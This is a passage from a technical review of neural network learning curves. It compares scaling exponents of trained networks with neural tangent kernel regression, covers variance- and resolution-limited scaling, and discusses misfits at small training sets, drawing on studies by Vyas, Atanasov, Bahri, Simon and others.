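### What a small difference in exponent costs

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured an exponent α of 0.307 for an image classifier and 0.213 for regression with its infinite-width NTK. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, or 9.6 times as much for the network and 26 times for the kernel. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 1,800 times as much data for the network and about 50,000 times for the kernel.

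Suppose the network and the kernel both have a test error of 15% at 500 examples and follow exact power laws. At 500,000 examples, the network's error is 1.8% and the kernel's is 3.4%. The kernel needs about 10.5 million examples to reach 1.8%, 21 times as many as the network, and this multiple grows as the target error falls.

When the exponents are equal, the kernel needs a fixed multiple of the network's training data to match its error. If the kernel's error is always 1.5 times the network's and both fall with an exponent of 0.213, that multiple is 6.7. A linear theory that overestimates the network's error by a constant factor would still predict the fraction by which each doubling of the data reduces it.

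### Networks against their starting kernels

Vyas and colleagues needed datasets with hundreds of thousands of images, but only two classes to keep the kernel computations feasible. They used the dog and horse images from CIFAR-5m, and the SVHN house-number digits, classified as even or odd. They trained a small convolutional network with pooling and 64 first-layer channels on the animals, and a convolutional network without pooling on the digits.

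The researchers compared each network with regression on its own kernel at initialisation and with regression on the infinite-width NTK. All three models used squared error, the NTK parameterisation and the same optimiser settings, with a learning rate at which the linear models also converge. The three models therefore become identical as the width goes to infinity. They recorded the lowest test error in each run.

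| Task | Network | Infinite-width NTK | Starting kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs against horses | 0.307 | 0.213 | 0.185 |
| Even against odd digits | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The kernels' smaller exponents are mostly due to linearisation error, not slow convergence. When Vyas and colleagues solved the kernel regressions exactly on the animal task, with the best ridge penalty, the test errors were worse than with early stopping. However, the exponents describe the share of misclassified images, while the theory's formulas predict squared error, so the study does not test those formulas.

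The fitted curve has the form A(1/n + c)^α, where the constant c allows for a limit to the network's accuracy. This makes α larger than the slope of the raw data. The animal classifier's error was 15.0% at 500 examples, 8.1% at 4,000 and 4.1% at 64,000, so the slope was 0.30 between the first two sizes and 0.24 between the last two. The average slope, 0.27, exceeds both kernels' fitted exponents, and a positive c makes the kernels' raw slopes lower still. The network's error therefore falls faster than the kernels' in the raw data as well as in the fit, but a pure power law with α = 0.307 would predict errors that are too low.

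Vyas and colleagues then changed one setting at a time on the animal task:

| Change to the network or its training | Network's exponent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.307 |
| 16 channels instead of 64 | 0.276 |
| 1,024 channels instead of 64 | 0.279 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |
| All examples in every step | 0.294 |
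| No momentum | 0.310 |
| No early stopping, 512 channels | 0.292 |

Only the drastic cut in learning rate removes the network's lead over the infinite-width kernel, whose exponent is 0.213 (0.219 without early stopping). Much of the network's advantage on this task therefore seems to depend on reasonably large steps. Vyas and colleagues doubt that large steps are necessary in general. On an artificial task where the label is the product of two input signs, the network kept a lower error than both kernels even at learning rates so small that lowering them further changed nothing. They did not have enough compute to run the same check on images.

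With 4,000 training images, the linear copy's error fell steadily toward the infinite-width kernel's error as the width grew. The network's error fell at first, then rose toward the same value. This rise was larger on the digit task, with 1,000 examples and up to 4,096 channels. In theory, the two errors are equal at infinite width, so a very wide network must eventually lose its advantage over the copy. Vyas and colleagues point out that proofs of the equivalence need a width far larger than n, while practical networks usually have a width far smaller than n.

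A second-order expansion did not close the gap. Its learning curve on the animal task still fell more slowly than the network's.

### Variation between random starts

The infinite-width kernel also had a larger exponent than the network's own starting kernel. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2022) studied how random initial weights can produce such a gap. The inputs lay on a sphere in 10 dimensions, and the target was a polynomial of the input's position along one fixed direction. They trained fully connected networks with widths from 30 to 2,150 on 30 to 10,000 examples, and varied the scale of the output to make training lazier or richer. For each setting they trained 400 networks, one for each combination of 20 random initializations and 20 training sets.

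On this task the infinite-width kernel's error falls as n^(−2), because the whole target lies in a single group of eigenmodes. The error of lazy networks followed that curve at first, then flattened out above it. Most of this gap came from variation between random initializations, since it disappeared when the researchers averaged the outputs of 20 lazy networks trained on the same data from different initializations.

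The size of the effect follows from the kernel's randomness. At width m, the random part of the starting kernel is of order 1/√m and averages to zero at leading order. The trained network's prediction is then f_∞(x) + g(x)/√m, where f_∞ is the infinite-width prediction and g is a random function with mean zero. Averaged over starts, the test error is approximately

E_∞(n) + V/m,

where E_∞ is the infinite-width error and V is the mean square of g. Take E_∞ = n^(−2), V = 1 and m = 10,000, so that the second term is 0.0001. At 10 examples it adds 1% to the infinite-width error. At 100 examples the two terms are equal, and at 1,000 examples the network's error is about 100 times the kernel's.

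In this example the terms are equal at n = √m. Atanasov and colleagues defined the onset as the training-set size at which variation between initializations causes half the test error, and found that it grew roughly as √m. For a kernel whose error falls as n^(−α), they expect the onset near n = m^(1/α). This is m for α = 1 and m⁵ for α = 0.2, a typical value for images. The latter is far more data than is available in practice.

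That rule ignores constants and marks only the point where variance reaches half the error. Smaller amounts of variance can matter much earlier, as the gains from averaging linear copies on CIFAR-10 showed.

Feature learning delayed the point at which networks fell behind the infinite-width kernel. Networks with a small output scale had lower error than the kernel over an intermediate range of n, but higher error once n was large enough. A network that starts with a small output must change its kernel a lot to fit the labels, so its final kernel depends mostly on the labels, which are the same for every initialization, and little on the random initial weights.

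Atanasov and colleagues also found that, for lazy networks, averaging the kernels and running one regression gave lower error than averaging the networks' predictions. The choice made little difference to the error for networks that learned features.

They found similar effects in wide residual networks that classified CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles, using 512 to 32,768 training images. Richer networks had lower error at every size, and averaging helped the lazy ones more once the training set was large.

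In the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, the network gains on the infinite-width kernel as n grows, but on the polynomial task the kernel eventually has the lower error. The kernels' learning curves probably account for much of the difference. On the polynomial task, the kernel's error falls as n^(−2) and soon becomes smaller than the variation between random starts. On the animal images, the kernel's error falls so slowly that the benefit of better features is much larger than that variation.

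### Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

The V/m term is an example of what Bahri, Dyer and colleagues call variance-limited scaling in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). They classify learning curves by whether the model is much larger than the dataset or the dataset is much larger than the model.

| What grows | Model much larger than dataset | Dataset much larger than model |
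|---|---|---|
| Number of examples n | Resolution-limited: the loss falls as n^(−α), and α depends on the data | Variance-limited: the distance to the infinite-data loss falls as 1/n |
| Size of the model | Variance-limited: the distance to the infinite-width loss falls as 1/m | Resolution-limited: the loss falls as a power of p that depends on the data |

The argument for an exponent of 1 requires few assumptions. If the trained model approaches a limit as n or m grows, and the loss is smooth near that limit, the leading correction to the loss is proportional to the variance of the fluctuations around the limit, which falls as 1/n or 1/m. In the earlier formula for regression with equal eigenvalues, for example, the excess error approaches σ²p/n when n is much larger than p.

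Resolution-limited scaling depends on how densely the training examples cover the inputs. If the data fill a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a test input to its nearest training example shrinks as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. If the network matches the target at the training points and is nearly linear between them, its error at distance r from the nearest one is of order r². The squared error is then of order r⁴, or n^(−4/d), so α = 4/d. The exponent is 1 in 4 dimensions and 0.2 in 20 dimensions.

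Kernel regression theory describes the same behavior in terms of eigenvalues. Bahri and colleagues consider a special case of the earlier theory, where the eigenvalues and target weights follow power laws with the same exponent a and the loss falls as n^(−(a−1)). For a kernel with t continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)). If they fall no faster, a = 1 + t/d, so the exponent depends on the dimension. Equal exponents are a strong assumption, as the failure of the eigenvalue-only formula on Fashion-MNIST showed.

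The experiments support the variance-limited part best. The exponents were close to 1 for networks with on the order of 1,000 parameters trained on much larger datasets, across several architectures and losses. They were also close to 1 for networks with 64 to 11,585 neurons per layer trained on 100 examples, after the researchers subtracted the loss of each network's linearised copy.

To test the resolution-limited part, Bahri and colleagues used targets generated by random networks and inputs of dimension d, from 2 to 9. The measured exponents were close to 4/d. The relationship was much less clear on standard image datasets, where they had to estimate the dimension. Merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer groups left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images had a strong effect. They infer that networks may mainly learn the structure of the inputs, whatever the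 labels.

Vyas and colleagues found that, on the same dog and horse images, the exponent ranged from 0.185 for the starting kernel to 0.333 for a network with a high learning rate, so the dimension of the raw images alone cannot determine it. This is compatible with the theory of Bahri and colleagues, in which d is the dimension of the data as the trained network represents them. They also found larger exponents with trained features than with random ones. But their derivation assumes that the representation stays the same as n grows.

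### Regression with the final kernel

Vyas and colleagues and Atanasov and colleagues also ran regressions with the trained network's kernel. For each n, Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n examples, computed its kernel at the final weights and fitted a regression to the same examples. The regression's error was very close to the network's at every n, and was still close when they fitted the regression to n new examples instead. On the polynomial task, Atanasov and colleagues found the same agreement at three widths and throughout the range from lazy to rich training.

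The regression leaves out the network's output at the final weights and starts from zero, so it does not automatically match the network's accuracy. The two could also disagree because the trained network is a sum of contributions from every kernel during training, not only the last one. At each moment, the current kernel determines how the outputs change.

Regression with the final kernel K_f gives exactly the same predictions as the trained network if the kernel changes only by an overall factor g(t) while the outputs are changing. The training errors then obey de/dt = −g(t)(K_f/n)e. The factor g(t) changes the speed of learning but not the final prediction at x, which is k_f(x)·K_f⁻¹y for a network whose output starts at zero. Networks with small initial weights come close to this condition because their kernel aligns with the labels while the outputs are still small, and afterwards mainly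 grows in size.

The regression still describes a finished network rather than predicting one, which was the earlier objection to trained kernels. A match between the two can prove very little, as an extreme case shows. Let f be the output of any trained network, good or bad, and define the kernel K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′). Regression with this kernel on a single example x₁ with label f(x₁) gives f(x)f(x₁)/f(x₁)² × f(x₁) = f(x), provided f(x₁) is not zero, so it reproduces the network's output at every x. Feature learning moves a real final kernel in this direction by increasing its alignment with the labels, though not to this extreme.

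Regression on the right kernel accounts for the network's error, but a theory would still have to predict how that kernel depends on the training set. Vyas and colleagues tested whether one round of feature learning might be enough. They trained the network once on a fixed number of images, froze its kernel and measured a learning curve with it. The learning curve's exponent was 0.103 for a kernel from 16,000 images and 0.097 for one from 64,000, both below the starting kernel's 0.185.

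The frozen kernel from 64,000 images had lower error than the one from 16,000, so these low exponents do not mean that the frozen kernels are bad. A frozen kernel probably already contains most of what its network learned, so a few examples recover it and more add little. In tests by Wei and colleagues, however, pretraining on ImageNet raised the exponent. A kernel's exponent is therefore a poor measure of its quality unless one also knows its error.

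Training networks on more data kept improving their kernels. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on 500 to 1,024,000 images, extracted each network's kernel and fitted every kernel to just 500 images. The test error kept falling as the networks' training sets grew, over the whole range, even on the simple task of telling dogs from horses.

### How long the kernel keeps changing

Earlier researchers had reported that the kernel changes quickly in the first few epochs and slowly afterwards. To check this, Vyas and colleagues trained the animal classifier on 64,000 images and extracted its kernel at many points during training. They fitted each kernel to all the training images and plotted its test error against training time on log-log axes.

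For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the extracted kernel hardly improved, and the network and its linear copy behaved almost identically. The two then diverged, and the extracted kernel's error fell along a nearly straight line until the experiment ended at 32 epochs, when the training error was below 5%.

A straight line on these axes means that every doubling of training time reduces the error by the same factor. The error falls by the same proportion between epochs 16 and 32 as between epochs 1 and 2, although the later drop takes 16 times as long. On ordinary axes the same curve looks like rapid improvement followed by a slowdown, so both descriptions can fit the same data. Logarithmic axes are more useful for predicting a learning curve, because exponents measure proportional changes. Kernels extracted after 10 and 32 epochs still had smaller exponents than the full network.

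### Measuring kernels across model and dataset size

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (*Beyond Scaling Curves*, 2025) tested whether adding data and widening the network change the kernel in the same way. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they either widened the network while keeping the dataset small or added data while keeping the network small. In both cases the test loss fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.5.

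They summarised the kernel by its trace and its effective rank. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the parameters. The effective rank estimates how many eigenmodes matter. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of the trace, so two equal eigenvalues give a rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4.

Widening the network raised the effective rank and the trace at initialisation. Adding data lowered the effective rank and left the initial trace unchanged, but made the trace grow faster during training. Nikolaou and colleagues attribute the lower rank to the small network's limited capacity, which forces it to keep only the most useful directions. Similar loss curves can come from opposite changes in the kernel, so a matching exponent is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

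Their exponents of 0.5 also disagree with the value of 1 that Bahri and colleagues predict for the variance-limited regime. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that different learning rates and initialisations cause the disagreement. The fitting method could also matter. The prediction is for the gap between the loss and its limiting value, and a power law fitted to the loss itself has a smaller exponent whenever that limit is above zero.

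The same study looked for the width at which networks stop learning features. In fully connected networks on small datasets, the trace grew little during training relative to its starting value, and the effective rank stopped rising, once the width reached about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Nikolaou and colleagues note that feed-forward layers in large language models are far wider, with 14,336 neurons in Mistral-7B. This is weak evidence that such models are close to the lazy regime, because the width needed for lazy training grows with the training set, and language models train on far more data.

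Computing a full kernel is impractical for models of that kind. In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) introduced a measurement that takes less computation, which they call the spectral position. It is the average of the eigenvalues' shares of the trace, weighted by each mode's share of the current loss gradient. For squared error, that gradient is proportional to the list of training errors.

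In the two-example regression from the first section, the two eigenvalues make up 97.9% and 2.1% of the trace. At the start, 28% of the squared error lies in the fast mode and 72% in the slow one, so the spectral position is 0.28 × 0.979 + 0.72 × 0.021, or about 0.29. Once the fast mode has converged, the spectral position is 0.021. In general, it equals the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the parameters, divided by the product of the trace and the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the outputs. All three quantities can be computed from gradients on individual examples without forming the kernel matrix, and measuring them less than doubles the computation needed for training.

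The researchers measured the spectral position in language models of the Llama 2 design, trained on simple stories or on predicting the next pixel of CIFAR-5m images. It fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off early in small models and kept falling in larger ones, which also reached lower losses. Vision transformers, image classifiers with a similar architecture, showed the same ordering by size. The language models saw each example only once, so longer training also meant more data. The fall in spectral position resembles the linear theory, in which more data moves the cut-off κ towards smaller eigenvalues.

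The kernel's trace grew during full training, however. This growth offset roughly a factor of ten of the fall in spectral position, so the loss fell faster than it would have with a constant trace. When the researchers trained only the last layer on top of random frozen layers, the trace stayed constant. With frozen layers from a trained model, the spectral position reached lower values than with random ones at every model size.

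Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that larger models do better because they can learn from weaker modes, but a flatter kernel spectrum can also produce a low spectral position. A kernel with 1,000 equal eigenvalues, for example, has a position of 0.001 whatever the network has learned. The 2025 study found that wider networks have a higher effective rank, and so a flatter spectrum, at least among small fully connected networks. Some of the difference between large and small models may therefore reflect the shape of their kernels. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that settling the mechanism would take experiments that control the spectral position directly, which they have not run.

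## Misfits at small training sets

Most of the comparisons so far concern the slope of test error over wide ranges of n. For training sets of up to a few thousand examples, a predicted curve can miss a network's test error even if the slopes agree at larger n. Possible causes are formula error, linearisation error, noisy measurement, and measuring a different loss from the one in the theory. The theory also predicts some curves that look wrong, so those are not misfits.

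### Error that rises with the first examples

With no training data, the regression outputs zero everywhere, so its test error is 1 if the target has mean square 1 and the labels have no noise. Simon, Dickens and DeWeese (2021), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Eigenvalues Accurately Predict Generalization*, the first version of *The Eigenlearning Framework*, calculated the slope of the error at n = 0 and found that it is positive for many targets, meaning that the first examples raise the error rather than lower it.

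The slope follows from the κ equation. With no ridge and n close to zero, κ is much larger than any eigenvalue, so the equation gives κ ≈ Σ_j λ_j/n and each learnability is about nλ_i/Σ_j λ_j. The fraction of a target in mode i that the regression misses, (1 − L_i)², starts at 1 and falls at the rate 2λ_i/Σ_j λ_j. The overfitting coefficient also starts at 1, but it rises at the rate Σ_j λ_j²/(Σ_j λ_j)². The test error is the product of the two, so its slope at n = 0 is

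Σ_j λ_j²/(Σ_j λ_j)² − 2λ_i/Σ_j λ_j.

With one eigenvalue of 0.5 and 500 eigenvalues of 0.001, the eigenvalues sum to 1 and their squares sum to 0.2505. The slope is then 0.2505 − 1 ≈ −0.75 for a target in the large mode and 0.2505 − 0.002 ≈ +0.25 for a target in one of the small modes.

Suppose the large mode is a constant function and half the labels are +1 and half −1, so none of the target lies in the constant mode. After one training example with the label +1, the regression fits half of that label with the constant mode and outputs about 0.5 for almost every input. The squared error is 0.25 on the inputs labelled +1 and 2.25 on the others, or 1.25 on average.

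According to the full formula, the error for a target in one small mode peaks at about 1.20 after two examples and returns to 1 after about 22. For a target spread over several modes, the initial slope of the error is the weighted average of the slopes for those modes. In this example, the error therefore rises at first if less than about a quarter of the target lies in the large mode.

Uneven eigenvalues cause the rise. If all p eigenvalues are equal, the slope is 1/p − 2/p = −1/p for every mode, and the error falls from the first training example. In general, the error rises for any mode whose eigenvalue is below Σ_j λ_j²/(2Σ_j λ_j), which is 0.125 in the example. Simon and colleagues point out that such modes always exist for a bounded kernel on continuous inputs. The kernel then has infinitely many eigenvalues with a finite sum, so some are arbitrarily small.

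An explicit ridge δ changes Σ_j λ_j to Σ_j λ_j + δ in both denominators. This makes the rise smaller, but removing it in the example would take a δ above about 124, and a regression with a ridge that large learns almost nothing from a few training points. The rise differs from the peak at n = p because it can occur without label noise and appears at the first few training points regardless of the number of features.

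Simon and colleagues proved that adding a training point never lowers the learnability of an eigenmode. In the example, the first point raises the small mode's learnability from 0 to about 0.001. Test error still rises because it also includes what the regression has wrongly learned in other modes.

### Networks and the first few examples

The same researchers tested the prediction on three sets of inputs: points on a circle, the 64 corners of a six-dimensional cube, and the surface of an ordinary sphere. On each they chose four eigenmodes as targets, three of which should have a rising error according to the slope formula. They solved the kernel regression exactly and trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons each. For both, the error of those three modes rose with the first few examples, as predicted. Since the networks agreed with the regression, the rise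 is a property of the regression and not a linearisation error.

The networks in these experiments were close to the theory's idealized conditions. The researchers subtracted each network's initial output, trained almost to zero training error and averaged over 30 random trials. They noted that higher learning rates sped up training but tended to match the theory less well.

They then varied the width, using networks of 500, 200, 100, 50 and 20 neurons per layer, with the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube as the possible inputs. The measured learnabilities stayed close to the infinite-width prediction even at 20 neurons, but the squared error grew slightly as the networks got narrower. It matched the prediction for most modes down to 50 neurons and agreed only qualitatively at 20. The paper's statement that the theory holds at a width of 20 therefore applies better to learnability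 than to test error. Even the narrowest network had about 1,460 parameters, more than five times the number of possible inputs, so the experiment did not test a network too small to fit its data.

The hardest target on this cube was the parity of all eight coordinates, on which the regression did worse than a model that memorises the training labels and outputs zero elsewhere. The memorising model has learnability n/256 on every mode. The learnabilities of the 256 modes add up to n, so their average is also n/256, and if one mode is above the average, another must be below it. Simon and colleagues proved that every kernel has at least one mode on which it does no better than the memorising model.

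### How few examples weaken the formula

The slope at n = 0 is accurate in these tests, but the derivation of the full formula relies on averages over many examples and many modes. One step assumes that every mode has the same κ, on the grounds that adding or removing a single mode barely changes it. With one training example x₁, this assumption can fail badly. The exact κ for mode i is then the sum of λ_j φ_j(x₁)² over the other modes, divided by φ_i(x₁)², where φ_j(x₁) is the value of mode j at x₁.

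Return to the spectrum with one eigenvalue of 0.5 and 500 of 0.001, and suppose every mode takes only the values +1 and −1, as on the corners of a cube. Then κ is 0.5 for the large mode and 0.999 for each small one. The formula uses 0.81 for all of them. The test error after one example also depends on how the modes' values are distributed, which the formula ignores:

| Target | Formula | Actual average, modes ±1 | Actual average, Gaussian modes |
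|---|---|---|---|
| Large mode | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One small mode | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.15 |

This formula error shrinks quickly as n grows. Removing the large mode frees at most one of the n units of learnability, so it changes κ by about 10% at n = 10 and by about 1% at n = 100.

The formula also predicts the average test error over training sets, but an experimenter may have only one. With Gaussian modes and a target in the large mode, the error after one example is about 1/(1 + z²)², where z is the value of the mode at that example. This error is 0.98 if z is 0.1 and 0.04 if z is 2. The test error from a single small training set can therefore be far from the average, even when the formula predicts the average accurately.

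*The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yang and Chaudhari, 2025) uses a toy problem to show how the formula can fail even without a network or noise. Each input is one of two perpendicular unit vectors, chosen with equal probability, and a linear model must learn a label for each vector. The model fails on a vector only if it never appears among the n training examples, which has probability 2^(−n). The average excess error is therefore 2^(−n) times the total signal, or 25% of it at n = 2, 3% at n = 5 and 0.1% at n = 10.

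The kernel for this problem has two equal eigenvalues, so the earlier formula for p = 2 predicts an excess error of (1 − n/2) times the signal. This is correct at n = 1. At n = 2 the formula predicts zero excess error, but half of all training sets still contain only one of the two vectors. The modes are far from Gaussian, since each is zero on half the inputs. Natural images fit the assumptions much better, although generalised cross-validation was also less accurate on them when the ridge was small.

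### Small training sets that a network memorises

Real networks can also have a large excess error at small n that is unrelated to the formula. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on five standard Gaussian inputs. The label was the first input plus noise of variance 0.09. Ordinary least squares on the five inputs, with no ridge, solves this problem easily. By the formula for n > p, its excess error at 500 examples is 0.09 × 5/495, or about 0.0009.

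On small training sets, the network fitted every label, including the noise, and its test loss was far higher than that of least squares. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, it stopped fitting the labels exactly, and its test loss fell to nearly that of least squares. The network had about 60,000 parameters, 20 times the number of examples at the threshold, so a shortage of parameters does not explain the change.

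The cause lies in the first phase of training. The network computes Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x), and its weights a_j and w_j start out very small. Small weights grow in proportion to their size, so the network's output stays near zero for a long time. But the direction of w_j changes at a rate that does not depend on the size of w_j. The neurons therefore settle into their directions before any of them is large enough to affect the output. This phase is called early alignment.

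While the output is near zero, the pull on neuron j is the average of y_k x_k over all the training examples, with a zero for each example where w_j·x_k is not above zero. Neurons with a positive output weight a_j turn towards this average and the others turn away from it. Since the true label is linear in x, the inputs x and −x contribute equally apart from noise. With unlimited data, every half of the input space therefore gives the same average, half the vector of true coefficients, so all the neurons end up pointing in one of two opposite directions.

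With few examples, the averages differ between halves of the input space because each half contains different examples and the noise does not cancel. Boursier and Flammarion proved that these differences shrink at least as fast as √(d log n/n), where n is the number of examples and d is the input dimension. Ignoring constants, this bound is 0.25 at 500 examples and 0.09 at 5,000, compared with a length of 0.5 for the common average. At 500 examples many directions remain, and the network can bend its function in enough places to pass through every noisy label.

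At the end of training, 69% of the neurons at n = 500 had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.9 with the least-squares direction. At n = 5,000, 91% were above 0.9.

Once the neurons have gathered in two bundles, they stay there, because training pushes neurons that are active on the same examples in the same direction. The 10,000 neurons then behave like two, whose sum is nearly a straight line through the data. For a restricted class of inputs and starting weights, the researchers proved that, at any width, each bundle converges to the least-squares fit on its own half of the data once n is larger than a constant times d³ log d.

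The experiments used Gaussian inputs and weights, which do not meet the theorem's conditions. A few neurons stayed unaligned, grew later and fitted a little of the noise. At 8,000 examples, the training loss was 0.082, about 9% below the noise level, and the test loss beyond the threshold was slightly higher than that of least squares.

The dependence on d is less certain than the mechanism. With ten inputs, the network stopped fitting the labels exactly at around 10,000 examples and came close to least squares only at around 80,000. These training-set sizes are about 3 and 27 times the threshold of 3,000 for five inputs, whereas doubling d multiplies d³ by 8.

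In the 8,000-example run, the network had reached a point where the gradient vanishes even though better solutions exist. Boursier and Flammarion continued this run for another 4 million steps while reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to about 0.00000001. They were testing whether the steps had been too large for the optimiser to settle in a solution that fits every label, an explanation Qiao and colleagues had proposed for one-dimensional inputs. The training loss fell only from 0.082 to just above 0.0815, which is evidence against both this explanation and the possibility that training stopped too early, a problem covered in the next section.

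Linear regression has no such points, because its loss is convex. If trained to completion, the linearised network would fit the noisy labels at both 500 and 5,000 examples, provided it had more independent features than examples. The misfit above the threshold is therefore linearisation error, and the real network does better there than the linearised one. No regression on one fixed set of features describes the whole learning curve, either. Below the threshold, the network resembles a regression on many features that fits its training data exactly, and above it, the network resembles a regression on only five features.

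The pattern held under several changes. With GeLU activations, a smooth version of ReLU, the network already failed to fit the labels exactly at 500 examples, whether trained with stochastic gradient descent or Adam. This is surprising because, in theory, infinitely wide networks with smooth activations should fit them. The researchers suggest that GeLU is nearly linear for small weights, which makes noise harder to fit. When a sum of five ReLU neurons generated the labels, the transition still occurred, but more gradually. All these tests used small starting weights, which early alignment requires.

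### Kernels that beat networks on small datasets

In the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, networks improved relative to their kernels as the training set grew, which suggests that the kernel may be ahead on smaller training sets. Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019) found this on CIFAR-10 in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*. They trained a ResNet-34 on 10 to 1,280 images and compared it with kernel regression using the infinite-width NTK of a convolutional network with up to 14 convolutional layers. The table gives test accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 10%.

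| Training images | ResNet-34 | Kernel, 14 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| 40 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| 160 | 28.3 | 30.5 |
| 320 | 33.2 | 36.6 |
| 640 | 41.7 | 42.6 |
| 1,280 | 49.1 | 48.9 |

The kernel's lead grows from 0.7 points at 10 images to 3.4 at 320 and disappears by 1,280. The lead at 10 images is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (2.0 for the network and 2.4 for the kernel), and the tie at 1,280 is also within the noise. However, an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, infinite-width networks had an error 6 to 8 points higher than their finite counterparts. The network therefore does overtake the kernel as the training set grows, though the exact size at which this happens is uncertain.

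The kernel is not derived from the ResNet's architecture, so the gap reflects both linearisation error and a difference in architecture. The same paper includes a cleaner comparison, between fully connected networks and the corresponding infinite-width NTK, on 90 small classification tasks from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. Average accuracy was 81.95% for the kernel and 81.02% for networks in the NTK parameterisation. Counting only differences of at least 0.1 points, the kernel was better on 52 tasks and the network on 25.

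On every task the network and the kernel were within 5 points of each other, while other methods, such as random forests, differed from them by up to 20 points on some tasks. The kernel therefore approximates the network well on these tasks, though it is usually slightly better. However, the researchers used the kernel in a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between classes, and the kernel's equivalence to trained infinite-width networks is known only for regression.

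Arora and colleagues suggest that the kernel does better because its output varies less from run to run. In the linear theory, random starts can raise test error when n is small. A linearised network fits the difference between the target and its random starting function f₀. Because regression is linear in its target, the network's error at any input is the error it would make in learning the target starting from zero, minus the error it would make in learning f₀ the same way. When this difference is squared, the cross term averages to zero because f₀ is equally likely to have either sign. The expected test error is therefore the error from learning the target plus the error from learning f₀ with the same n examples.

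The second error is largest when n is small. If the untrained network's outputs have a mean square of 0.1, the random initialization adds about 0.1 to the test error when the regression has learned almost nothing, and less as it learns the modes that make up f₀. Simon and colleagues subtracted f₀, which helps explain why their networks matched the theory with so few examples.

### Networks from a few images per class upwards

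A network may also do poorly on a small dataset because of its training recipe or the way its loss is measured. In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained many architectures on subsets of MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, from a few examples per class up to the full datasets. They used held-out data to choose the learning rate for each architecture and training-set size, and kept the number of steps the same for every subset. On ImageNet they trained for 250,000 steps of 256 images, so a training set with 2.3 images per class passed through the network about 28,000 times.

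Under these conditions, larger networks performed no worse than smaller ones. With 2.3 images per class, a ResNet-101 with four times the usual number of channels, and so 16 times the parameters, did as well as the standard one or better. The width needed for near-optimal results hardly depended on the dataset. For the ResNet-101, it was about 384 channels in the first block with either 10,000 or 1.2 million images. The test loss had no clear spike at the point where a network could just fit its training data, though it was visibly irregular there for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10.

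The choice of loss had a large effect. Without correction, the cross-entropy on new images rose steeply during training on small subsets, while the share of misclassified images stayed roughly flat, because the networks grew more confident in their predictions, including the wrong ones. For example, a two-class model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen class a probability of 80% has a cross-entropy of 0.50. If training multiplies its logits by 7.2, that probability rises to nearly 100% and the cross-entropy rises to 2.0, with the same 20% error rate.

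Bornschein and colleagues removed most of this effect by dividing all outputs by a single number, the temperature, fitted on held-out images. The corrected cross-entropy then followed the error rate closely at all training-set sizes. A regression formula predicts squared error and does not account for overconfidence on a few examples, so an uncorrected cross-entropy curve can disagree with the formula at small n even if the network classifies as well as the regression.

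They also found that the ranking of architectures almost never changed with the size of the training set. No pair of curves crossed by more than the uncertainty between random seeds. They propose that this holds generally for networks large enough to fit their data, which would allow engineers to choose an architecture using a small subset. The crossing between the kernel and the ResNet-34 shows that the rule does not hold when comparing a network with kernel regression. The network's features improve as data are added, while the kernel stays fixed.

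### One prediction against a whole curve

Simon and colleagues ran a demanding test on small artificial problems. They computed a single regression prediction before training and compared it with a network's training and test errors from the smallest dataset to the largest. In the later version of the paper, they also predicted both errors as functions of training time, using the rule from the first section that stopping at time t resembles a ridge with δ/n = 1/t.

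In this approximation, κ cannot fall below either 1/t or κ₀, the value of κ for the same n with no ridge. Early in training, 1/t is larger than κ₀, so the size of the training set hardly matters and every run follows the curve for unlimited data. A run leaves that curve, and its excess error appears, when t is about 1/κ₀. For eigenvalues of 1/i², this happens at t of about 4,100 with 100 examples and about 406,000 with 1,000 examples.

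For kernel regression with an NTK on two-class MNIST, the predicted curves stayed within one standard deviation of the measured ones. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, in which runs on smaller datasets split off from those on larger ones. But the researchers trained it with cross-entropy and randomly altered images, so its curves can be compared with the predicted ones only in shape.

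Recent studies come close to the full test without completing it. Karkada and colleagues predict whole test-error curves on real images, but only for kernel regression. For neural networks, they checked only the order of learning. Fully connected networks in the feature-learning regime learned polynomials of the CIFAR-5m images in the order implied by the kernel's predicted eigenvalues. The order could match even if the networks needed far fewer examples than the kernel to learn each polynomial.

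Yang and Chaudhari do follow real networks, but their calculation needs the training run itself. They imagine training the same network twice from the same start, once on all n examples and once with one example left out, and comparing the two losses on the left-out example. Averaged over examples, this difference Δ is close to the generalisation gap, the test loss minus the training loss. It changes during training as

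dΔ/dt = −c Δ + ε.

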